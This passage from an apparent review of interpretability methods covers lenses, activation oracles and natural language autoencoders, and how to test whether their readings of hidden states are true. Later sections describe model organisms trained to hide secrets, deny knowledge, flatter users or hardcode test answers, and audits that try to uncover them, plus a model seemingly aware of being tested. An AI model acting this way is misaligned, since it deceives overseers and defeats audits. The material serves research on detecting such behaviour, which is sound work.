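h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), the length of h is 5, so the oracle rescales v to (0, 5), adds it to h, and continues from (3, 9). It would get the same result if v were (0, 20). The oracle can therefore use a state's direction but not its length.

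Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks very different from the training data. On models with a planted secret word, for example, an oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. They also inserted into an oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's states and the original model's, a kind of input it had never received in training. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. An earlier method that needs adjusting for each task scored the same.

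More varied training data helped. Ten of twelve combinations of model and test gave their best result with the full mixture. However, a 2026 follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, finds problems with both the LatentQA conversations and the token-prediction task. It proposes a better set of conversations, states from several layers and positions, and text that the model under study wrote.

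An oracle almost always gives an answer, because it isn't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as a native Russian speaker could answer "yes" based on the question alone.

### Rebuilding the state from its description

Question-and-answer training needs examples with known answers, but nobody has a complete list of what a hidden state contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by training two models together. A verbalizer writes a description z of a hidden state h, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the average squared error

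L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt state, and every original state has been scaled to length 1. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returns h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the states and h̄, and 0.15 between the states and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

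Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A KL-divergence penalty helps keep the text readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, notes that the reconstructor's own hidden state after reading a description differs from the state it has to rebuild. A learned affine map converts the first into the second.

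The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. A published training run for Qwen3.6-27B, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reached a similar FVE, starting reinforcement learning at 0.53 and levelling off around 0.78. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE.

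Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A lens might have shown "Russian" too, but the descriptions also showed how the word related to the user.

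Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with the rhyme "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. When they added enough of it, the next line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5.

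Adding a "mouse" direction might favour the word "mouse" whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that increased odd answers more than a random direction did. The edit contained no number that the model could repeat. This supports the description, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

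### Where the answer comes from

A description of a hidden state can be false, and even a true one may not reveal anything about the computation. Suppose a model is given the question about web-spinning animals, and a description of its hidden state mentions "spider". The hidden state may contain that concept, or it may contain only the words of the question, from which the describing model works out "spider" by itself. The description is the same in both cases, but the researcher has found an intermediate concept only in the first.

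Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether such descriptions contain privileged information in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They define this as something a researcher can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Earlier work had tested descriptions on facts such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues repeated these tests and added a control in which the same model received the original text but no hidden states. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact.

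| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no hidden states | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading the hidden states gave no advantage on average. A high score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a method reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues next trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the states at layer 15, which researchers call text inversion. When an ordinary Llama answered from this rebuilt text, its average score was again 0.64. A describing model could do well by recovering the prompt and answering the question itself.

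Their third test used facts the describing model couldn't know. They trained the target model on biographies of invented people, each with a favourite food, a country of origin and four other attributes. The prompts contained a person's name but not the answer. When the attributes fitted common associations with the name, the LatentQA-trained model got the country right 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, the figure fell to 3 percent. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on everything.

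In the shuffled version, the answers matched the original associations better than the facts the target had learned, so the describing model was mostly basing its answers on the name. Li and colleagues then reversed the test, so that only the describing model had learned the invented facts. It still gave the "right" answer in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the attribute, although the target had learned nothing about the people in question. Some of these answers may be right by chance, but none can be faithful readings of what the target had learned.

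The describing model may have failed partly because the hidden states contained little of the biographies. In a version of the test with at most ten possible values per attribute, a probe trained directly on the states reached only 18 to 38 percent accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues answered the criticism by rebuilding the shuffled test, since the original data wasn't public. Their oracles had trained only on the original models, so they couldn't know the invented facts. They gave the right answer about 14 percent of the time on open models and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5 percent for untrained open models. This is good evidence that an oracle can read something beyond the prompt, but much weaker evidence that a particular answer is right, since about six in seven were wrong on the open models. The fine-tuned models themselves gave the right answer over 80 percent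 of the time when asked openly, so asking them would have been easier in this case.

Descriptions can also do better than the text-only control. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model answered more accurately from autoencoder descriptions of a few hidden states than from the text itself. So the descriptions contained information that the model did not report from the text.

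This doesn't fully establish where the information came from. The verbalizer had learned from Claude's descriptions of texts, which often include genre and style, and that training may have made it better at detecting these features in a text it had partly recovered. A fairer control would be a copy of Qwen with the same training but with the text as its input.

### Good reconstructions with false descriptions

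A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "cookery" for texts about sport and "sport" for texts about cookery. The reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild every state perfectly. The documentation for one of the released verbalizers, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, presents the verbalizer and reconstructor as a way to measure how much of a state the description captured, but that measurement would not detect the swap.

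*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test on Qwen2.5-7B, shows that something close to this can happen. The researchers trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. In one description, of a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude changed the art's origin to Portuguese fishing villages. A Claude model then judged the claims that each trained verbalizer made about new texts.

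| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two versions rebuilt hidden states almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims. Reinforcement learning had also made the normal version less truthful than it was after the warm start, when 21 percent of its claims were true.

One likely reason is that most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from a few correct details. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false descriptions. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of the usual descriptions, which covers the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can decode.

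Training removes text that doesn't help distinguish one hidden state from another. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. A false statement can still help distinguish states if it consistently appears for some and not others.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect the swap of cookery and sport, because the swapped meaning would survive all three changes.

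Descriptions from Anthropic's own autoencoders are more accurate than those from the Qwen ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites figures for Opus 4.6 in which 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. The Opus autoencoder's fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.61, lower than Qwen's. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

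Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims are more often true. On average, deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. People want the tool for claims about what the model suspects or intends, and reading the text can't confirm those.

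An indirect way to test the descriptions is to change the model's state and see whether they change too. In Anthropic's safety tests, some descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, although it didn't write this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic, such descriptions became rarer or stayed equally common. This result is ambiguous because a verbalizer that only recovered the text would also find fewer signs of a test. Steering is more informative because it leaves the prompts unchanged. Adding a direction for "this is a test" made the descriptions more common in all six sets of prompts, and subtracting it made them less common.

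Results on mathematical reasoning are less encouraging. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* looked for the steps behind answers that a model gave without writing out its reasoning. It concluded that autoencoders for open models could reveal these steps "possibly, but definitely not reliably". The reconstructions seemed too imprecise to track differences as small as the details of a calculation.

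Bazzani and Mossing tried a similar test, in which a description passed if it mentioned a plausible method for the problem. A verbalizer could pass by recognising the problem and guessing a suitable method, so passing would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving.

They also partly reduced false claims by rewarding the verbalizer, in a final 50 training steps, for claims that a judge could confirm from the text and penalising it for false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, with little harm to results on most other tests. Applying the reward throughout a long training run had made the descriptions vague. The judge could check only statements about the text, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's thinking also became more reliable.

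### Cost and grounding compared with a lens

A trained lens takes very little compute to apply. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B took a warm start and then a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. An oracle takes much less compute to train and can give short answers, but the user has to know what to ask.

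Averaging the states of neighbouring tokens reduces the number of descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal when a model had invented a result, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

The larger difference is how closely the output depends on the state. A lens may produce a word that is misleading or that the model doesn't use, but a researcher can find the direction responsible and remove it. A verbalizer passes the state through billions of weights to produce a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of a state led to a claim, and that the verbalizer could make its own inferences. The oracle extension of the Jacobian lens has the same limitations, although its fixed reconstructor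 rules out a private code.

A coordinate swap with the Jacobian lens can test a claim about a single concept, such as a planned rhyme, without using the verbalizer or its reconstructor. This test doesn't work for a claim such as "the model thinks the user is really Russian", which has no single token direction to swap. That claim became convincing only when the researchers found the faulty training data.

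## How can anyone tell that a reading is right?

Researchers usually test a reading by checking whether it agrees with the model's output, whether it recovers a step they know in advance, whether changing the hidden state changes the output as the reading predicts, or whether the reading helps someone investigate the model. A reading can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Researchers have to use these tests because they can rarely confirm a reading by finding its cause in the training data, as Anthropic did with the supposedly Russian user.

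### Does a hidden state have one correct reading?

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that it does, and that the model itself determines what it is. They begin with the final layer, where the unembedding divides the space of hidden states into one cell per token. A state z belongs to the token whose unembedding row w gives the smallest value of

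‖z − w/2‖² − ‖w‖²/4

This expands to ‖z‖² − w · z. The first term is the same for every token, so the token with the highest logit has the smallest value. A cell is the set of final states for which a given token has the highest logit.

The geometric lens reads an earlier state by running the remaining layers on that position alone, so every later attention head puts its full weight on that position. The reading is the token whose cell the state ends up in. The method needs no training, sample text or second prompt.

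In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the later layers add (−6, 6) to the halfway state (7, 1). Suppose that an MLP always adds (−5, 5) of this, and a head brings the remaining (−1, 1) from another token. The geometric lens adds only the MLP's part to the halfway state, giving (2, 6). The logits are then 0.9 for "Paris", 1.8 for "Rome" and 1.3 for "the", so the geometric lens reads "Rome", while the logit lens reads "Paris".

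Both readings follow from the model alone, and each correctly answers a different question. The logit lens gives the output the model would produce if the later layers added nothing, and the geometric lens gives the output if those layers received nothing more from other tokens. Ma and Wolfinger don't show why the second question should define what the state means. The geometric lens leaves out whatever the state supplies to later positions, such as the country that an attention head copies from "Barcelona" to the end of a prompt. It also sets attention weights to 1 even where they may be close to 0 in a normal run.

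One test of the geometric lens used prompts that describe a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then ask which city the Louvre is in. The answer is still Paris, but most models named one of the distracting cities more than 90 percent of the time. At layer 20, the geometric lens gave the right city as the top token in 38 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for Patchscopes and 15 percent for the logit lens, averaged over four models and three sets of such prompts.

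This is weak evidence that the right city was already in the state. The geometric lens cuts off the other tokens, including the distracting cities, so the later MLPs may have retrieved "Paris" only because that interference was gone. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 based on earlier results with the geometric lens, so the choice may have favoured that lens. They left interventions for future work.

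In a post introducing the paper, *Is there even a ground-truth for LLMs’ internal representations?*, Ma concedes that confirming any lens as the true one is circular, because it requires knowing the truth already. The way out would be two independent methods that reach the same answer. He also says that a true lens needn't be the most useful one for every purpose. Until someone gives a better reason to prefer one definition, it is more productive to ask which claim a reading supports and how a bad lens could appear to support it:

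| Evidence | What it can establish | How a bad lens could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the output | The state is enough to predict the output | By running the remaining layers and reporting the result |
| Recovery of a known step | Someone can work out the step from the state | By recovering the prompt and solving the problem itself |
| Effect of an intervention | The model responds to the direction that the researcher changed | By finding a direction that pushes the output word directly |
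| Help to an auditor | The readings lead to better guesses | By suggesting a lucky question that the auditor settles in another way |

### Tasks in which every step has a name

Nobody can be sure which steps a large model takes on an ordinary question. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) reduced this problem by training small models on tasks with a known series of steps, each a token in the vocabulary. In one task, the input names a starting entity and a list of relations, rather like asking for the employer of a given person's mother. Training rewards only the final answer. The models are looped transformers, which pass their states through the same three blocks repeatedly. They were trained on lists of up to 11 relations.

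One of the two designs studied holds the current entity at the position where it will give its answer. The logit lens ranked the correct entity first at that position after every pass, even on lists longer than any in training, but it rarely did so at the positions of the relations.

To test whether the model uses the entity the lens shows, researchers replaced the state with one from another problem. Suppose the lens shows "Ada" in the original state and "Ben" in the replacement, and the next relation in the original problem is "employer". If the reading is right, the model should continue with Ben's employer. The model did apply the original problem's next relation to the other problem's entity with high accuracy.

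The other design passes the entity from one position to the next. On 64 problems with 14 relations, Liang and colleagues replaced the state at position 5 with one from a problem with a different starting entity. The predicted new entity appeared at position 6 in 91 percent of cases, and the model's final answer changed as predicted in 73 percent. When they replaced the state at position 12, beyond the training length, the predicted entity followed in 56 percent.

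Decoding and replacement together provide strong evidence that these readings are correct and that the models use them. But the test strongly favors the logit lens. In the design that keeps the entity in one place, the number of passes depends on the length of the input, so training on short lists already requires an answer that the unembedding can read after a few passes. Ordinary language model training doesn't require this of the middle layers.

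The state at a relation's position encodes both the relation and whether the model has already used it. Liang and colleagues took a relation that the model was about to use and replaced its state with the one from two passes later. The share of correct next steps fell to 9.4 percent. Adding the average difference between "ready" and "used" states restored it to its normal level of 93.8 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 9.4 percent. The relation in the input never changed, so a lens could have named it correctly in both states without showing which state the model would act on.

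Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran similar tests on a three-layer model that reasons in vectors instead of written words. It solves chains such as

s₂ = s₁x₂ + 1, s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1

and keeps only the remainder after division by 50. If s₁ is 3, x₂ is 4 and x₃ is 5, then s₂ is 13 and s₃ is 66, which leaves 16. The model produces six vectors, called latent steps, before it answers.

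The logit lens showed s₂ at all six, with an average probability between 36 and 71 percent. Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong value of x₂ and copied in single states from the correct run. A state from the marker just before the latent steps restored the right answer every time if they copied it after the second layer. States from the first latent step restored it in about 80 percent of cases and states from the second in about 70 percent, at least in the earlier layers, but states from the later steps never did.

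In another experiment, the answer position could attend to only one of the latent steps and markers. Any one of the first four steps was enough to preserve most of the accuracy, which suggests that s₂ is not just a leftover in the third and fourth steps. The two results are compatible if the answer position draws on several copies of s₂. Correcting one late copy would then not outweigh the wrong ones, but the same copy would be enough when it is the only one available. The lens still showed s₂ in the fifth and sixth steps, but neither experiment found that the model used it there.

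A lens can also miss a step because the model never takes it. On chains with four or more operations, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate numbers. Part of the reason is that some multiplications discard information. Multiplying by 25 and then dividing by 50 leaves a remainder of 0 or 25, depending only on whether the previous number was even or odd, so the model can ignore most of what came before. With a prime number in place of 50, only multiplying by 0 loses information. When Liang and Pan made this change, the model became less accurate and the readings faded or disappeared. The "known" step is therefore just the one a person would take, and its absence from a reading is evidence against the lens only if an intervention shows that the model took it too.

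### Making a model say "coffee"

Interventions can also test a reading when the steps of the computation are unknown. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging a method by whether raising one of its features makes the model write about that feature. It compares the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

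In one study, researchers tested readings by editing them and checking whether the model's text changed to match. This requires a way to convert each method's features back to hidden states. For the logit lens, they set the score of "coffee" to a multiple of the highest score and converted the scores back with a pseudoinverse. They tested ten topics, including chess, snow and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in the model's next 30 tokens. To compare the methods fairly, they measured how far each edit moved the hidden state relative to the state's length, and had another model rate whether the text still made sense.

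The two lenses generally did best. When the text had to stay within one point of its normal coherence rating, the logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent. The other methods usually needed much larger edits, although a dictionary trained with labelled concepts did about as well as the lenses on the only model that had one. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods. On harder targets, such as religious language or answering in French, no method worked consistently across models, and the logit lens couldn't be used for French because no token stands for it.

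The probes recognised the topics with 100 percent accuracy on test sentences, but their directions were poor at making the model write about those topics. A direction can separate two sets of sentences perfectly even if the model doesn't use it to write them. Bad labels hurt the sparse autoencoders' results. For example, one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead.

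The benchmark is weaker evidence that readings are right. The logit lens's direction for "coffee" is derived from the unembedding, so adding it raises the logit of "coffee" directly, even if no later layer reacts. The edit could therefore succeed even if the lens had misread every state. Success also doesn't identify a single true direction, because the edits from sparse autoencoders were almost at right angles to those from the lenses, even where both worked.

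Later evidence has mostly confirmed the practical result. Bhalla and colleagues cite AxBench, an independent benchmark from 2025, as finding much the same. Coordinate swaps with the Jacobian lens are a more demanding test because the model has to produce an answer that the swapped words don't name, as when "ant" leads to "6". Comparisons with prompting have moved to the more realistic task of finding out what a model is hiding.

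### Can an auditor use the readings?

Researchers test such tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour or secret that the researchers know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows encoded instructions and refuses to reveal them. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it.

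A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret. It was given a conversation with the audited model and, in some trials, the output of a tool such as the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. On ordinary prompts, these tools improved its guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues then took readings from the same model before it learned the secret. These readings either did not help or made the guesses worse, except for a small gain on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. This control rules out that any list of plausible words would have helped.

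The tools did less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. They still helped with the encoded instructions and the user's gender, but starting the model's reply for it, for example with "My secret is:", worked over 90 percent of the time. For the secret word, hardly anything worked on direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which would leave nothing for a lens to read.

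In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test larger and more open-ended. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four different methods to instil each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

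With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools, which used another model to write many varied prompts and collect the answers, raised this to between 52 and 58 percent without looking inside the model being tested.

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the model was trained. The five tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only simple training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. When the training against confessing was more thorough, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

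That verdict applies to one way of using the logit lens. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the lens to 50 general questions, at layer 50, and kept the positions where its output differed enough from the model's final output. Such questions may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in discussions of AI regulation. They didn't test a tuned or Jacobian lens.

The agent also failed to follow up on good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never looked for hardcoded answers. In another case, readings from the autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. A poor audit score can therefore result from a wrong reading, a correct but uninteresting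 reading, or an auditor that missed what a reading meant. This makes auditing a bad test of whether a tool's readings are true, though it is a good test of whether the tool is worth using.

### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

The right answer is known for a model organism, but it may be unusually easy to read from the model's hidden states. In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their three kinds of model only on data related to the secret. The internal tools did unrealistically well on the secret word because this training had shifted the models' hidden states towards it in general. When they retrained those models with ten times as much unrelated chat data, the advantage shrank.

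*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere et al., 2026) compares two ways of planting a behaviour in a model organism. Most model organisms acquire the behaviour in a separate round of fine-tuning after ordinary training has finished. The other method mixes it into the original post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The paper applies the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a steering method to the resulting models.

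How easily these tools found the behaviour depended strongly and unpredictably on details of the training, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. According to the researchers' summary, mixing the behaviour into post-training "fairly often" made it harder to find. A tool's score on one model organism may therefore depend as much on that model's training as on the tool.

This doesn't establish that natural behaviours are harder to read. Mixed-in training is closer to how a real model might develop an unwanted behaviour, but the researchers still chose the behaviour and wrote the examples. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also warns that planting a behaviour may make a model less coherent and less capable, and therefore less like the models that companies release.

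*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a usable organism shows the behaviour reliably when it is supposed to, keeps the original model's general abilities, and produces text and hidden states without obvious oddities on unrelated prompts. Earlier studies have mostly reported only how often the behaviour appears. Until studies report more, the best defence is to test a tool on organisms trained in several different ways, and to distrust a result that appears in only one of them.

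### Controls for a lucky hit

Someone who looks through enough layers, positions and words will find a striking reading in any model. Suppose a lens ranked the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 at random, afresh at every layer. One particular word would reach the top ten at a given layer with a probability of 10/50,257, or 0.02 percent. The probability of at least one hit over 25 layers is

1 − (1 − 10/50,257)²⁵ = 0.5 percent

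That seems safely low, but each bit of freedom in the search raises it:

| What counts as a hit in the top ten | Chance with random rankings |
|---|---|
| One word at one layer | 0.02% |
| One word at any of 25 layers | 0.5% |
| Any of ten related words at any of 25 layers | 4.9% |
| Any of ten related words at any of 25 layers and 20 positions | 63% |

Real lenses don't rank words at random, which can make matters worse. On a question about geography, a lens might fill its top ten with names from a pool of 200 places. Any one of them then has a 5 percent chance at each layer and a 72 percent chance over 25 layers, although the lens knows nothing except the topic. (Neighbouring layers usually give similar readings, so 25 layers offer fewer than 25 independent chances. If they amounted to five, the figure would be 23 percent.)

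No formula can capture all this, so it is better to measure the rate of lucky hits. One can shuffle the concepts among the prompts, so that the question about France counts as a hit only if "Japan" appears, and repeat the same search. If the real pairing gives 40 hits in 100 prompts and the best of 999 shuffles gives 24, the chance of doing so well by luck is about 1 in 1,000. Both counts include any search over layers and positions, so no further correction is needed for it. The shuffle should stay within a category, such as countries, because otherwise a lens that picks up only the topic will score well. For the same purpose, Ni and Zou subtracted hits for an unrelated concept of the same kind when they tested the Jacobian lens.

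Word frequency needs a separate check because the logit lens's success on GPT-2 came partly from a constant that favours common words on every text. Comparing a lens's score with that of a baseline that ignores the hidden state, such as the lens's average output over unrelated text, shows how much of the score comes from word frequency. If "time" ranks 30th on a prompt about clocks and 35th on average, its rank is almost no evidence that the hidden state encodes anything about clocks.

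Lenses and describing models that learn from data also need to be tested on a model that lacks the knowledge they are meant to find. For a planted secret, this is the model before fine-tuning, as in the study by Cywiński and colleagues. For general claims about what a model has learned, it can be a copy of the model with random weights. If a method finds "spider" in a random network, the word came from the prompt or from the method's own training. The text-only controls that exposed confabulation work on the same principle.

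Claims about geometry also need random comparisons. Ma and Wolfinger point out that the right angles and regular shapes reported for families of concepts also appear for random, meaningless sets of words, because the space has so many dimensions. In their test on a small model, Phi-2, a classifier separated animal words from plant words with an error of 11 percent. When they mixed the two groups at random, the error rose to 48 percent, about the same as guessing.

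Interventions also need a random direction as a control, like the one Liang and colleagues used. It must be as long as the direction being tested, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a model.

### A protocol for testing a new lens

The following procedure is for a lens that is supposed to show intermediate concepts. It combines the most useful parts of these studies.

1. Write about 200 questions with a known intermediate concept, in pairs that share an answer. For example, the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower and that of the country with the Brandenburg Gate are both the euro, but the intermediate concepts are "France" and "Germany". A lens that only predicts the output can't tell such a pair apart.
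2. Keep the questions on which the model gets each single step right as well as the whole. If it can't say where the Eiffel Tower is, the lens has no "France" to find.
3. Use half of the questions to choose the layers, the token position, the cutoff (such as the top ten) and the accepted synonyms. Record these choices, preferably in public, before running the other half.
4. On the other half, count the hits for the new lens and for the logit lens. Repeat both counts with concepts shuffled within their category, with the lens's average output in place of its reading, and with a lens fitted to a copy of the model that has random weights.
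5. Swap the concepts in the hidden state. Exchanging "France" for "Japan" should change the currency to the yen. Exchanging "France" for "Germany" should leave the euro in place but change the answer to a question about the capital. Random directions of the same length should do neither.
6. Swap the answers themselves, "euro" for "yen", starting at different layers. If this works from the same depth as swapping the countries, the country directions may be pushing the answer directly.
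7. Before treating a missing word as evidence, put the concept into a state on purpose, for instance by patching in a state from a prompt that names it, and check that the lens can find it at that layer.
8. For a lens meant for audits, give an investigator the same time and the same chat access with and without the readings, and include a group that uses prefilled replies instead. Use model organisms trained in at least two ways, and add readings from the models before the planting as a control.

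A lens that passes steps 4 and 7 but fails step 5 may still be useful for forming hypotheses, since its words can be decoded from the state even if the model doesn't use them there. A lens that passes step 5 but fails step 4 is a steering method, and its readings deserve no special trust. Step 8 can fail for reasons unrelated to the lens, so it is worth checking the transcripts for correct clues that the investigator ignored.
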